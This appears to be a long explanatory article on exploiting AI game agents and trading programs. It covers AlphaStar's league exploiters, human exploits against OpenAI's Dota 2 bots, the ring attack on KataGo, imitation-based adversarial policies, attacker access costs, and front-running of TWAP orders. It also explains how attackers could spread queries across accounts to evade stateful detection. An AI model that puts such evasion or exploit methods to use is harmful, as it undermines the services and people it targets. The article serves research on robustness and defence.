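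The match tested all parts of the program together, so its result does not show how much the repairs contributed. Libratus was already strong without them. Before the match, Brown and Sandholm tested it against their earlier program Baby Tartanian8, which had won the 2016 computer poker competition. The blueprint alone lost by 8 thousandths of a big blind per hand, within the margin of error. When Libratus also solved the later rounds during play, it won by 63 thousandths.

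### AlphaStar's internal exploiters

In StarCraft II, each player picks one of three races, gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy the opponent's buildings. Strategies often beat one another in loops, which ordinary self-play handles badly. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained AlphaStar in a "league" of twelve agents that learned at the same time. They periodically saved a frozen copy of each agent as a new opponent for the others, collecting almost 900 copies over 44 days.

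| Type of agent | Number | Opponents | When it starts over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | Itself, other main agents and all saved copies | Never |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Main agents, current and past | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps |
| League exploiter | 6 | All saved copies | 25% chance after beating every saved copy in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |

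When an exploiter is reset, it returns to a network that DeepMind trained to imitate human games. Without resets, it might keep refining one trick. Starting again from human play encourages it to look for a different trick, while the main agents keep practicing against saved copies of the earlier exploiter.

The league picks most opponents according to how well the learning agent does against them. If $w_B$ is the share of games it wins against opponent $B$, the chance of playing $B$ next is

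$$\frac{f(w_B)}{\sum_C f(w_C)}$$

where the sum covers all candidate opponents $C$. For main agents, $f(w)$ is usually $(1-w)^p$, with $p$ a positive constant. An opponent that the agent always beats gets no games, while a rare strategy that still defeats it gets many.

When a main exploiter is losing badly, the league matches it against older versions of the main agents, weighting each version by $f(w) = w(1-w)$, where $w$ is the exploiter's win rate against it. A version that the exploiter beats half the time comes up about 13 times as often as one it beats 2% of the time. Choosing opponents this way deals with the problem that stopped Timbers and colleagues' chess exploiters, which lost every game.

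Each of the twelve agents trained on 32 TPUs for the full 44 days. Nine were exploiters, so exploiters used 75% of the compute in this stage, or about 12,700 TPU-days. The three main agents used the rest.

The training system processed about 50,000 steps a second for each agent, so a main exploiter reached its limit of 4 billion steps in roughly 22 hours, about 2% of the time that the agents it targeted had trained for. However, the exploiter started from a network that already played better than 84% of ranked human players, so it didn't have to learn the game in that time.

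The exploiters seem to have improved the main agents. In a smaller experiment with one map and one pairing of races, main agents trained without exploiters reached an Elo rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. The 284-point gap between the lowest and highest ratings means the stronger agent should win about 84% of games.

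In the full league, the main exploiters did worse as training went on, which Vinyals and colleagues take as a sign that the main agents were becoming harder to exploit. KataGo did not show the same trend, as the compute needed for a new ring exploiter had not risen after several repairs. But AlphaStar's exploiters may have missed some weaknesses, because each had only about a day to find them, and some of KataGo's took much longer than that to find. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023) also reports that exploiters trained to pursue specific goals are much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's were.

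### Whether people could exploit the finished AlphaStar

DeepMind tested AlphaStar on Battle.net, the game's official online service. The final version played 30 games with each race and ranked above 99.8% of active human players. These games provide little evidence about exploits, because AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts and the service picked its opponents. A player who noticed a weakness would not have known that the opponent was a program, and would have had little chance of playing it again.

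Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test did not directly measure how AlphaStar would perform under repeated play. In an earlier round of testing, AlphaStar lost its anonymity after 50 games, and DeepMind ended the round while the program's rating was still rising. For the final version, the team spread the games over several accounts, which made repeated play even less likely.

An earlier version of AlphaStar beat professionals in private but then lost its live professional match (OpenAI, 2019). That one loss doesn't show that the final version had a weakness people could exploit repeatedly, and DeepMind's published results don't settle whether it did.

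### The one-on-one Dota 2 bot

Dota 2 is normally a game for two teams of five. Each player controls a hero, buys items for it and fights alongside computer-controlled soldiers called creeps to break through to the enemy base. OpenAI began with a simpler one-on-one version and, in August 2017, brought a bot for it to The International, the game's world championship.

OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that the professional Pajkatt lost to the bot 2–1 on Monday of that week, but won a game by buying an item called a magic wand unusually early. The bot had trained only with purchase lists that OpenAI had approved, none of which included an early wand. OpenAI added Pajkatt's purchases to the training lists and let the bot continue its self-play. The bot then beat another professional, Arteezy, 10–0 on Wednesday, and Sumail, a leading one-on-one player, 6–0 on Thursday.

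The bot seems to have learned more from the repair than how to survive one list of purchases. Sumail noticed that it had learned to cast spells from where its opponent couldn't see it, which keeps the opponent's wand from charging, a rule OpenAI's team hadn't known about. Sumail also won two of three games against Wednesday's version of the bot, so a day of further training may have made a large difference, although three games are too few to be sure.

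On Wednesday afternoon, OpenAI's newest Dota 2 bot was losing a lot of health early in each game, apparently because it had learned to bait other bots into attacking. As a temporary fix, OpenAI used Monday's bot for the opening and the new one for the rest of the game, and finished combining the two 20 minutes before Arteezy arrived. Further self-play later corrected the problem.

OpenAI announced that week that its bot was undefeated against many top professionals. At the same event, it let visitors try to beat the bot by any means they liked. Over more than 1,000 games, they found three kinds of exploit:

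- A player could lure the bot's creeps into chasing them around the map, again and again, until the bot's undefended tower fell.
- Two cheap items made a player faster than the bot at the start, which was enough to kill it once. The player then had to use that lead to kill it again.
- Several highly ranked players killed the bot early by landing three to five spells in quick succession.

Only the last of these took great skill. OpenAI expected it could fix all three in much the same way as Pajkatt's trick, but its team was moving on to the five-player game and didn't report fixing them. The first repair had added one unusual set of purchases to the training, and visitors then found another that worked, the speed trick.

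### OpenAI Five and the public

OpenAI Five, the bot for the five-player game, lost to two professional teams at the 2018 championship. OpenAI then continued training it until it had used eight times as much compute, and in April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. The further training improved the bot generally rather than fixing a particular exploit. The new version won 99.9% of games against the 2018 version, but they played under the newer version's rules, which favored it.

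OpenAI knew that clever strategies could beat its one-on-one bot. To find out whether they could also beat OpenAI Five, it opened OpenAI Five to the public from April 18 to 21. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games and that OpenAI Five won 99.4% of them, losing 42 games to 29 teams.

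OpenAI counted 3,140 games as wins for OpenAI Five because the human team quit, sometimes right after the players had chosen their heroes. Without those games, the bot won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%. Losses were rare on either count, but over 40% of all games were not full attempts to beat the bot.

Few teams beat OpenAI's bot more than once. According to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, one team won ten games and the other 28 winning teams had 32 wins between them. ONE Esports reports that the ten wins came in a row. A team with an even chance in each game would win ten in a row about once in a thousand tries, so this team had probably found a reliable method.

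The players exploited several of OpenAI Five's habits. They avoided large fights, which the bot was good at, and attacked buildings in different parts of the map. They escaped using invisibility, which the bot handled poorly. They also intercepted the creeps moving toward their own base, which made the base's buildings much harder for the bot to destroy. Once they had exposed the bot's main building, they destroyed it quickly with items that do extra damage to buildings.

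Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that nobody had found the kind of easy exploits that work against human-programmed bots. The results mostly support him, since a method that any team could copy would probably have produced more than 42 wins. But he acknowledged that some parts of OpenAI Five were a clear weakness that more training would not change. OpenAI had written fixed rules for tasks such as buying items, and repairing an exploit of those rules would require new code.

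OpenAI made no repairs during the trial. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that OpenAI had switched off the bot's learning, so every team met the same version and could repeat whatever worked. OpenAI then retired the bot from competition. It also trained another agent, Rerun, from scratch with the final code and settings. Rerun took about a fifth of the original's compute and won over 98% of games against it.

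Rerun won nearly every game against OpenAI Five with 20% of the compute, by playing better rather than by targeting a specific weakness. It needed less compute because the original run had spent much of its training on older versions of the game and the code.

### Games per attacker and speed of repair

The contests gave attackers very different chances to learn from their games:

| Program | Games against people | Repairs | Evidence that the repairs held |
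|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus | 120,000 hands | Up to three each night | Won the match, but the effect of the repairs is unknown |
| AlphaStar | 90 by the final version | Throughout its training | No test with repeated play |
| One-on-one bot | Over 1,000 at the public event | Within days for Pajkatt's trick | Beat later professionals, but visitors found new tricks |
| OpenAI Five | 7,257 | None during the trial | None to test |

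The totals can be misleading because a hand of poker is much shorter than a game of Dota 2, which takes about 45 minutes. They also don't show how often each attacker got to try again. A professional played about 30,000 hands against Libratus, while the average team played OpenAI Five 2.3 times, so the bot's 99.4% win rate mostly measures how it did against teams that had hardly played it before. Players shared the bot's weaknesses on Reddit and Discord, which helped make up for this inexperience, but they had only four days. A longer trial against the same frozen bot would have given other teams time to learn the method that won ten games.

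People can find exploits in far fewer games than a trained exploiter needs. Even at 45 minutes each, the public games against OpenAI Five would add up to about 227 days of play, while the bot had trained on 45,000 years. The ring exploiter that beat KataGo trained on about a million games. Human players already understand the game well and can discuss what they notice, so they don't have to discover everything by trial and error.

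Libratus benefited from making repairs quickly, before the professionals could collect much evidence about a new bet. Its problem was also unusually well defined, because the self-improver could list the bet sizes missing from the blueprint and compute a response to each one. OpenAI could also respond to Pajkatt's magic wand within days, but it had no similar list of the strange things a Dota 2 player might do. In 2017, OpenAI wrote that the five-player game would need a system able to handle situations it had never seen.

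## How much access to the victim an attacker needs

The average team in OpenAI's public trial got 2.3 games against OpenAI Five. The ring exploiter got about a million against KataGo, because its developers could run KataGo on their own machines. Attacks differ greatly in how much contact with the victim they require:

| What the attacker can do | Example | Amount used |
|---|---|---|
| Run the victim's network on any position | Ring exploiter against KataGo | 1.01 million games, plus queries on positions that never came up in them |
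| Play without limit | Robot exploiters | 20 million time steps each |
| Collect a limited number of games | Poker exploiters built from recorded hands | 100,000 to a million hands |
| Nothing before the attack itself | Ring exploiter against other Go programs | None |

### A million games on somebody else's server

If KataGo had been available only on a public Go server, where a game takes half an hour, one account playing day and night would have needed about 58 years to play 1.01 million games. A thousand accounts playing in parallel would have needed three weeks.

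The server's owner can charge for games, limit how many each account plays per day, and make new accounts harder to open. Let $G$ be the number of games, $c$ the fee per game, $k$ the cost of opening an account and $b$ the number of games an account plays before the owner closes it. The attacker pays

$$G\left(c + \frac{k}{b}\right)$$

The table uses invented prices, including a fee of 10 cents per game, and assumes 1,000 accounts are open at any time. In the first two rows the owner never closes an account, so the attacker doesn't pay for any accounts beyond the original 1,000.

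| Games per account per day | Owner closes accounts after | Cost per account | Time | Total bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | Never | $5 | 21 days | $106,000 |
| 5 | Never | $5 | 202 days | $106,000 |
| 5 | 100 games | $5 | 202 days | $151,500 |
| 5 | 100 games | $50 | 202 days | $606,000 |

A daily limit only slows the attacker, who can make up for it by opening more accounts. Identity checks that raise the cost of an account to $50 matter much more, provided the owner also closes suspicious accounts quickly. At an assumed $1 per GPU-hour, all 2,223 GPU-days of compute for the ring exploiter would cost about $53,000, and in every row the attacker pays more than that for access. Much of that compute went to running KataGo, which the server's owner would now pay for.

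### Paying for network queries

Training an exploiter with gray-box access takes far more queries than games. If the exploiter makes 100 moves per game and its search runs KataGo's network up to 600 times per move, training for about a million games takes up to 60 billion queries. KataGo makes only about 100 million moves in those games. If a service charged a tenth of a cent per position, the attacker could pay up to $60 million, while a customer who analyzed 100 games of 200 moves each would pay $20.

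How much these queries help depends on the victim. Wang and colleagues raised the passing exploiter's win rate against KataGo with 8 visits from 15% to 88% by running KataGo's full search to predict its replies. But against KataGo with 16 visits, the exploiter won only 8% of games even with these better predictions.

### Learning to predict the victim from its play

An attacker who can't run the victim's network can still train an exploiter by playing against the victim, as Gleave and colleagues did with their robot exploiters. According to *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, such attacks need no access to the victim's observations, actions or rewards. The attack in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also relies only on interaction, and it tailors the exploiter's rewards to the victim during training.

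Other attackers record what the victim does and train an imitator, a network that predicts the victim's next action. *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) assumes that an attacker can see the victim's observations and actions because the two players share an environment. The attacker uses this data to approximate the victim's policy and estimate when the exploiter's behavior influences the victim most, then rewards the exploiter for changing the victim's actions at those moments.

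In the robot games, the imitating exploiter reached a 50% win rate after 11 million training iterations, 45% fewer than the 20 million needed by the method of Gleave and colleagues. In a simulated game of Pong, it needed 1.0 million instead of 1.3 million, or 23% fewer.

Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, train the imitator and the exploiter together. A third network learns to tell the victim's real play from the imitator's, and the imitator learns to fool it. At every step, the exploiter receives the imitator's prediction of the victim's next action as an extra input. These are the win rates in the games from the earlier robot experiments:

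| Game | Method of Gleave and colleagues | Later method without imitator | With imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 48% | 80% | 89% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 56% | 68% | 67% |
| Sumo Humans | 22% | 36% | 72% |
| Sumo Ants | 10% | 2% | 3% |

The imitator made a large difference only in Sumo Humans. The figures in the first column are well below the 93% and 86% that Gleave and colleagues reported for their median victims in the first two games, so the comparison may make the newer methods look better than they are.

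Bui and colleagues then hid the victim from the exploiters by replacing its position in their input with zeros. In Sumo Humans, the exploiter with the imitator still won 66% of games, while the other two methods won 0% and 1%. The imitator could still see the victim, and its predictions apparently gave the exploiter enough information to fight.

The attack still takes more than a few games. Bui and colleagues' experiments took 45 million time steps, including retraining the victims afterward. Wang and colleagues considered a similar imitator for Go, which would have made their attack black-box, but left it for future work. They expected it to need even more data than the one for robots. The million training games would have supplied about 100 million of KataGo's moves, but nobody knows whether that would be enough to train the imitator.

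### How good a copy has to be

An attacker could also train a copy of the victim and attack the copy offline, so most of the games wouldn't be played on the victim's server. The exploiter would then be tuned to the copy's behavior, including anywhere it differs from the victim's.

Bui and colleagues prove a limit on how much a small difference between the two can matter. Let $Y^*$ be the most that an exploiter can earn against the real victim. Let $Y(\epsilon)$ be what a best response earns against the least profitable policy that differs from the victim's by at most $\epsilon$ in every state. Then

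$$|Y(\epsilon) - Y^*| \le \frac{\gamma\sqrt{2\ln 2}\,R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon}$$

Here $R$ is the largest reward possible in one step, counted as the exploiter's reward minus the victim's, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. With $\gamma = 0.99$, total reward lies between $-100R$ and $100R$, so the difference cannot exceed $200R$. But the formula already gives a bound of $198R$ if the victim chooses equally often between two actions and the copy chooses between them 51% to 49%. So the guarantee is useful only for nearly perfect copies. A rougher copy may work in practice, but the attacker has to test the exploiter on the real victim to find out.

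Some attacks use much smaller samples. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes, for comparison, an attack that trains a copy of the victims on only 5,000 steps. *SEBA* (2025) queries the victim for its actions, but needs fewer queries because it trains a model of the environment to generate practice data. However, both attacks slightly alter what the victim observes. An opponent in a game can't do this and has to steer the victim through many moves. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which also studies altered observations, notes that learned copies reduce the need for access to the victim's internals but may add errors or extra queries.

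### Exploiting a poker player from recorded hands

Recorded games are a poor substitute for direct access to the victim if there are too few of them or they are the wrong kind. In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, Johanson and Bowling (2009) built exploiters for limit hold'em from a victim's past hands, with both players' cards shown. They modeled the victim using how often it took each action in each recorded situation, and assumed it would call in situations with no record.

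An older method, restricted Nash response, computes a strategy against an opponent who follows a model of the victim with probability $p$ and plays freely otherwise. At $p = 1$, the strategy is a best response to the model. When the model was built from fewer than 100,000 recorded games, raising $p$ made the exploiter win less from the real victim and become easier to beat.

The attacker also needs recordings of the victim playing the right opponent. A million hands were enough when the victim had played Probe, a simple bot that never folds and calls or raises at random. A million hands of self-play were useless because they didn't include the situations that the victim avoids against itself but an exploiter would lead it into.

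Playing like Probe at a real table costs money. An attacker that lost 750 thousandths of a bet per hand over 100,000 hands, as a player who always folds would, could take about 2.7 million hands to win the money back. That assumes it then won 28 thousandths per hand, the most the victim could lose to an exploiter that used the same simplified version of the game. Luck also makes such a small edge hard to detect. Johanson and Bowling give a standard deviation of about 6,000 thousandths of a bet per hand, so an attacker would need roughly 176,000 hands to confirm from the results alone that the exploit works.

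Their newer method relies more on the model in situations with many recorded hands and less in others. They report that it performs well even with very little data.

### Finding the exploit on an open program

An attacker needs much less access to the victim if it develops the exploit on a similar program that anyone can download. Wang and colleagues ran the ring exploiter, without further training, against two other superhuman Go programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. Its search still used KataGo's network to predict the opponents' replies, so it kept mispredicting their moves.

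These are high win rates for an exploiter that loses to novices. In the discussion below the 2023 post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a member of Wang's team estimated that a person who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked player would be among the best 250 players. KataGo's creator, David Wu, also reported there that Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third program, MiniGo, misjudged ring positions as badly as KataGo did. He thought the win rates were lower mainly because the exploiter had trained only against KataGo.

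An exploiter can also become too specialized to reliably beat another version of the same program. For much of its training, the passing exploiter won over 90% of games against both the newest KataGo network and an older one. It then adapted so closely to the newest network that its win rate against the older one fell to about 22%.

People have been better at transferring the attack to other victims. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on Wang's team, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot available on the KGS Go server, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move.

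The method also works against closed programs. In early 2023, the evidence was a video in which two strong Chinese programs, FineArt and Golaxy, misjudged ring positions. Wang's team noted that the video did not prove anyone could set up a ring against these programs in a real game. By the time the paper appeared at a conference later that year, people outside the team had beaten FineArt with the ring attack.

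Restricting access to the final victim does little to stop an attacker who can search for weaknesses on their own machines. Under the strictest rules in the table of server prices, Pelrine's 15 games would have cost $51.50. The million games that uncovered the weakness were played on the researchers' own machines, where nobody could charge for or limit them.

*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports successful transfer in two Atari games. The attack was trained on 40,000 recorded games played by substitute agents, and the choice of substitutes made little difference to the result. This attack also alters the victim's input, so the result doesn't show that a trained opponent would transfer as well. Transfer depends on the victim sharing a weakness with the agents used in training, which an attacker can't be sure of before trying.

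### Watching for the search

A service can also look for signs that someone is searching for an exploit. One method, stateful detection, was designed for image classifiers. The service stores each account's recent queries and compares every new query with them. An attacker often sends a long series of nearly identical images to see how small changes affect the classifier's output. Ordinary users rarely do this, so the service can block an account that sends too many close matches.

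The attacker can spread the series of queries over many accounts. The service can counter this by comparing queries across accounts, but that takes more storage and may flag unrelated people who submit the same popular image. An attacker who can guess how the service measures similarity can also make larger changes between queries, but then learns less from each answer. Comparing queries doesn't detect an attacker who searches on an open program instead.

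Similarity between submitted positions would be an especially poor sign of an attack in Go. Every game starts from the same empty board, and many players use the same openings. A customer analyzing a game also submits long series of positions that differ by a stone or two, much as an exploiter's search does.

An attacker's wins are easier to notice, but they come late in training. The ring exploiter had completed 42% of its training steps before it could beat KataGo's strongest network, even when the network played without search. Until then, an owner who offered only that network would have seen a weak player who kept losing. Once the exploit works, any owner who checks the results should notice a player who makes novice-level moves beating a superhuman program. Owners therefore have a better chance of catching someone who uses an exploit repeatedly than someone who is still looking for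 one.

### Opponents nobody can reset

Some commentators on the Go attack argued that people are safer than programs partly because nobody can reset and replay them. An attacker can't erase a Go champion's memory after each game, get the champion's replies to billions of positions, or start against a weaker version and work up. A champion who lost to a strange trick would think about it before the next game. Wang and colleagues note that people who play bots on public servers have an advantage, since they can try again and adjust while the bot stays the same.

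The argument is about why exploits against a particular person take so much effort to find, not whether they exist. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* compares the Go attack to ordinary preparation, in which a player studies the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's games with a computer and uses whatever refutation it finds. One commenter imagined querying a simulator of Carlsen millions of times, and doubted that beating him this way would count as the attacker's own win.

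This kind of preparation gives an attacker much weaker access than a simulator does. A chess professional has thousands of recorded games, and they only show positions that the player and past opponents chose to enter. The computer mostly finds moves that would be good against anyone, so it doesn't need to predict which mistakes Carlsen in particular will make.

People share many weaknesses, so an attacker doesn't need repeated attempts on the same person. A con artist can try a story once on each of a thousand strangers, keep the parts that work and drop the rest. The finished story may then work on someone who has never heard it. An attacker can't reset a person and try again, but this mainly protects people from exploits tailored to them individually. Against tricks that work on nearly everyone, they depend more on warnings from earlier victims, which have to reach them before the con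 artist does.

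## Trading ahead of large orders that algorithms execute

A trading firm that wants to exploit a fund's orders can't reset the market and try again. It sees each order once, mixed in with everyone else's trades, and loses money when it guesses wrong. However, the program that carries out the order may be far simpler than KataGo or a poker bot. Some of these programs buy the same number of shares every few minutes until they finish.

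### Why funds split their orders

Most electronic exchanges use a limit order book, a list of offers to buy or sell at stated prices. A buyer in a hurry takes the cheapest offers first. These usually cover far fewer shares than a large fund needs, so if the fund bought everything at once, it would have to accept much more expensive offers. Instead, the fund splits its order into small pieces and waits for new offers between them.

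Splitting the order doesn't stop the price from rising. Barone and Lillo (2026), in *Trading in the Sunshine or in the Shade*, give the usual rule of thumb for how far an order of size $Q$ moves the price by the time it finishes:

$$I(Q) = Y\,\sigma_D\left(\frac{Q}{V_D}\right)^{1/2}$$

Here $\sigma_D$ is the stock's daily volatility, $V_D$ is its daily trading volume and $Y$ is a constant. If $Y$ is 1, an order for 4% of the daily volume in a $50 stock with 2% volatility raises the price by 0.4%, or 20 cents.

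Jafree, Jain and Firoozye (2025), in *When AI Trading Agents Compete*, describe three standard ways to schedule the pieces:

- Time-weighted average price (TWAP) programs trade equal slices at regular intervals.
- Volume-weighted average price (VWAP) programs follow the market's historical volume pattern, so they trade more at times of day that are usually busy.
- Percentage-of-volume programs keep their trades at a constant share of current market volume.

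### Spotting the pattern

In a 2013 study of Nasdaq messages, Hasbrouck and Saar found regular cycles of activity, which they attribute to programs that execute clients' orders. The broker Themis Trading describes their chart of a typical ten-second interval as having a large spike on every second and a smaller one on every half-second. The economist John Cochrane explains the pattern as the result of many programs checking the market once per second, with clocks closely synchronized to the exchange's.

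Trading also bunches up within each minute. Volume tends to be highest in the first few seconds, according to a CFA Institute (2013) digest of research on this pattern. Near the close of US trading, the first second of each minute accounts for over 8% of that minute's volume, according to *Volume clock* (hoangquant, 2013), a blog that relays the same research. An even spread would put 1.7% in each second.

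These bursts combine the activity of many programs, so they only show that scheduled orders are common. To profit, a trader has to find one order, work out whether it is a buy or a sell, and judge whether it will continue. One clue is an imbalance between buying and selling that returns at the start of every minute.

False alarms are a problem, though. If each regular burst were equally likely to be buying or selling, ten in a row would be purchases about once in 1,000 tries, so a trader watching 1,000 stocks would see about one such run by chance at any time. Even when a run does come from a fund's order, it doesn't show how much the fund still has to buy.

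### An order for 100,000 shares

Suppose a fund uses a TWAP program to buy 100,000 shares over one trading day, in 100 slices of 1,000. Assume the price starts at $50.00 and rises steadily by 2 cents for every 10,000 shares bought, ending at $50.20. The fund pays an average of $50.10 per share, so its implementation shortfall, the extra cost compared with buying everything at the starting price, is $10,000.

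Now suppose a fast trader recognizes the order after ten slices, when the price is $50.02. The trader buys 20,000 shares at an average of $50.04 and pushes the price to $50.06. The fund's next 70,000 shares raise it to $50.20. The trader then sells its 20,000 shares to the fund at that price, which completes the order. The trader makes 16 cents per share, or $3,200, and the fund's shortfall rises by the same amount.

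But other traders who recognize the order might compete to sell to the fund. The last row of the table assumes that this halves the price rise for the remaining 90,000 shares:

| What other traders do | Fund's shortfall | Fast trader's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody recognizes the order | $10,000 | None |
| One trader buys ahead of the fund | $13,200 | $3,200 |
| Many traders compete to sell to the fund | $5,950 | None from buying ahead |

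Buying ahead is also risky. If the fund had finished after the first ten slices, the price might drop back to $50.00 before the trader could sell. Selling 20,000 shares would then push the price down further, so the trader would receive an average of $49.98 per share and lose $1,200. With a bid-ask spread (the gap between the best buying and selling prices) of 1 cent, buying and then selling the shares costs another $200. A correct guess earns $3,000 and a wrong one loses $1,400, so the trader has to be right about a third of the time to break even.

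News and other people's trades move the price much more than the fund does. With 2% daily volatility, the profit on the trader's position has a standard deviation of about $17,900, roughly six times the expected gain. Even if the trader guessed correctly every time, the expected total profit would reach twice its standard deviation only after about 140 such trades.

### When traders exploit an order and when they compete to fill it

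The theory behind the second row of the table comes from *Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2005). They model a trader who has to sell, such as a hedge fund that can't meet its lender's demand for more collateral. Other traders sell at the same time and buy back later. This makes the price fall further, so the distressed trader gets less for its assets. The other traders can even profit from triggering the crisis.

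In a rival theory, a large trader can benefit from announcing its order, a practice economists call "sunshine trading". Barone and Lillo trace the theory to a 1991 analysis by Admati and Pfleiderer. Sellers usually charge a large buyer more because the buyer may know something they don't. If they can tell the buyer has no private information, they can offer a better price. An announcement also gives more traders a reason to join the market, although the benefit is limited if most of them would have joined anyway. Traders who don't announce their orders may pay more, because the remaining hidden orders are more likely to be informed.

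Some of the sellers could be other funds. Van Kervel, Kwan and Westerholm (2018) identified 30,092 large orders in Finnish stocks. While an average order was active, large orders in the opposite direction made up 17.3% of market volume, compared with 8.2% for those in the same direction. A fund that hides its order may therefore miss a natural trading partner. If a trader buys ahead of the fund, another fund's selling may keep the price down.

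Which theory applies depends partly on how quickly prices recover after a trade. *Liquidity, resiliency and market quality around predictable trades* (Bessembinder, Carrion and colleagues, 2016) presents a model in which even a single strategic trader with no competitors helps a predictable seller if the price impact reverses quickly. More competition always improves the market in this model. In the earlier example, buying ahead works only because the price stays high after the trader's purchases. If new offers brought it back down within minutes, the trader could earn more by selling to the fund at each small peak and buying back in between.

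### Fast traders around 5,136 Swedish orders

van Kervel and Menkveld (2017), in *High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders*, combined private records from four large investors with public data on ten high-frequency trading firms. These firms use very fast programs to trade with their own money, and usually end the day holding few shares. The data cover Swedish index stocks from January 2011 to March 2013. An average order was worth $2.2 million, or 3.9% of the stock's daily volume, and took 156 trades over 4.3 hours.

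Van Kervel and Menkveld compared the firms' behavior with three theories. For a fund that is buying, these predict:

| Theory | What fast traders do | Price afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Market making | Sell to the fund | Falls back |
| Predatory trading | Buy early, then sell to the fund | Falls back |
| Back-running | Buy after taking time to recognize an informed order | Stays up |

None of them fits perfectly. The firms first sold to funds that were buying, until their combined position was about −$20,000 per order. If an order lasted more than about seven hours, they switched to buying and eventually held about $300,000 of the stock. Only about 500 buy orders, a sixth of the total, were still active when this buying became statistically significant.

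The researchers also looked at periods with similar prices and volume in which none of the four investors was trading. The early selling appeared there too, but the later buying mostly did not. This suggests the firms were reacting to the large orders and not just to rising prices.

The firms bought most heavily alongside orders that had a lasting effect on the price, which fits back-running better than predatory trading. A one-standard-deviation increase in the firms' trading in the same direction as the investor was associated with a $4,480 higher execution cost for the investor, but only $850 more gross profit for the firms. The firms may not have caused the whole $4,480, because a fund that buys on good information would probably see the price rise anyway. Van Kervel and Menkveld don't claim the relationship is causal.

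The trader in the worked example recognized the order after 39 minutes. In Sweden, the firms took about seven hours to switch sides, even though the investors built their positions at a steady pace on average. The average order didn't last that long, and most of these orders finished before anyone exploited them in this way.

### A rule change in Canada

Korajczyk and Murphy (2019), in *High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades*, had better evidence of cause and effect. They used order-level data from Canada, where a change in regulation had made high-frequency traders less active. Bid-ask spreads then widened, but large institutional trades moved prices less. Fast traders therefore seem to have lowered costs for people making small trades while raising them for some large funds. The drop in price impact was greatest for informed orders, as the back-running theory predicts.

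Only part of this extra cost came from exploitation. In another version of their abstract, Korajczyk and Murphy attribute two thirds of the fast traders' competition with institutional orders to inventory management and one third to back-running. A market maker that has just sold shares to a fund may need to buy replacements, and it then competes with the fund even if it hasn't recognized the fund's large order.

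### Orders that everyone can see coming

Announced orders test the two theories more directly because an attacker doesn't have to detect them. Some oil funds hold futures, which are contracts to buy oil on a later date. Before a contract expires, the fund has to sell it and buy one that expires later, a trade called a roll. The funds announce their rolls in advance, as Bessembinder and colleagues explained in a 2012 presentation.

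Bessembinder and colleagues examined prices and individual trading accounts around one large fund's rolls and found no evidence of systematic predation. On roll dates, spreads were narrower and the order book held more offers, from more accounts. Wall Street had usually blamed the fund's poor performance on predatory trading, according to Goyenko (2012), in *Predatory or Sunshine Trading*.

The rolls were still expensive because the fund had to trade so much. In a draft of the paper, Bessembinder and colleagues estimated the average execution cost at 3% per year. The oil futures market is also unusually active, with about 850 of the contracts nearest to expiry trading each minute on roll days. An announced order in a thinly traded stock might attract fewer competing sellers.

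Barone and Lillo studied orders on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange with a built-in TWAP (time-weighted average price) program. The program trades every 30 seconds, and anyone can see the order's direction, total size and duration from the start. They compared 465,000 of these visible orders with 4.3 million hidden ones, which they reconstructed from runs of same-direction trades by one address. Between the start and end of an order, prices moved about 9 basis points (0.09%) less for visible orders than for comparable hidden ones. On the median visible order of about $9,100, that difference is worth at most about $8.

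Hidden orders also had higher lasting costs when visible orders were already trading in the same direction, which fits Admati and Pfleiderer's prediction. Other traders responded to visible orders by offering about $4,200 more near the current price on the opposite side of the market.

But traders chose whether to use the visible program, and 86.6% of orders came from addresses that used only one of the two methods. Visible orders may have cost less because their owners had less private information, so a well-informed fund wouldn't necessarily save money by announcing its plans. The results still show that a completely predictable schedule need not be costly on average.

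### A market maker trained against a TWAP program

Jafree and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a market maker, an agent that continually offers to buy and sell, in a simulated order book. A TWAP program traded in the same market, and the market maker received a signal showing whether the program was buying, selling or absent.

The market maker was tested over 20 simulated buy orders and 20 sell orders. In the table, the Sharpe ratio is average profit relative to how much profit varies, and slippage is the program's implementation shortfall in basis points.

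| | Buy orders | Sell orders |
|---|---|---|
| Market maker's Sharpe ratio before the order | 39.6 | 38.2 |
| Market maker's Sharpe ratio during the order | 150.4 | −5.0 |
| Program's slippage without the market maker | 7.05 | 10.36 |
| Program's slippage with the market maker | 0.24 | 2.31 |

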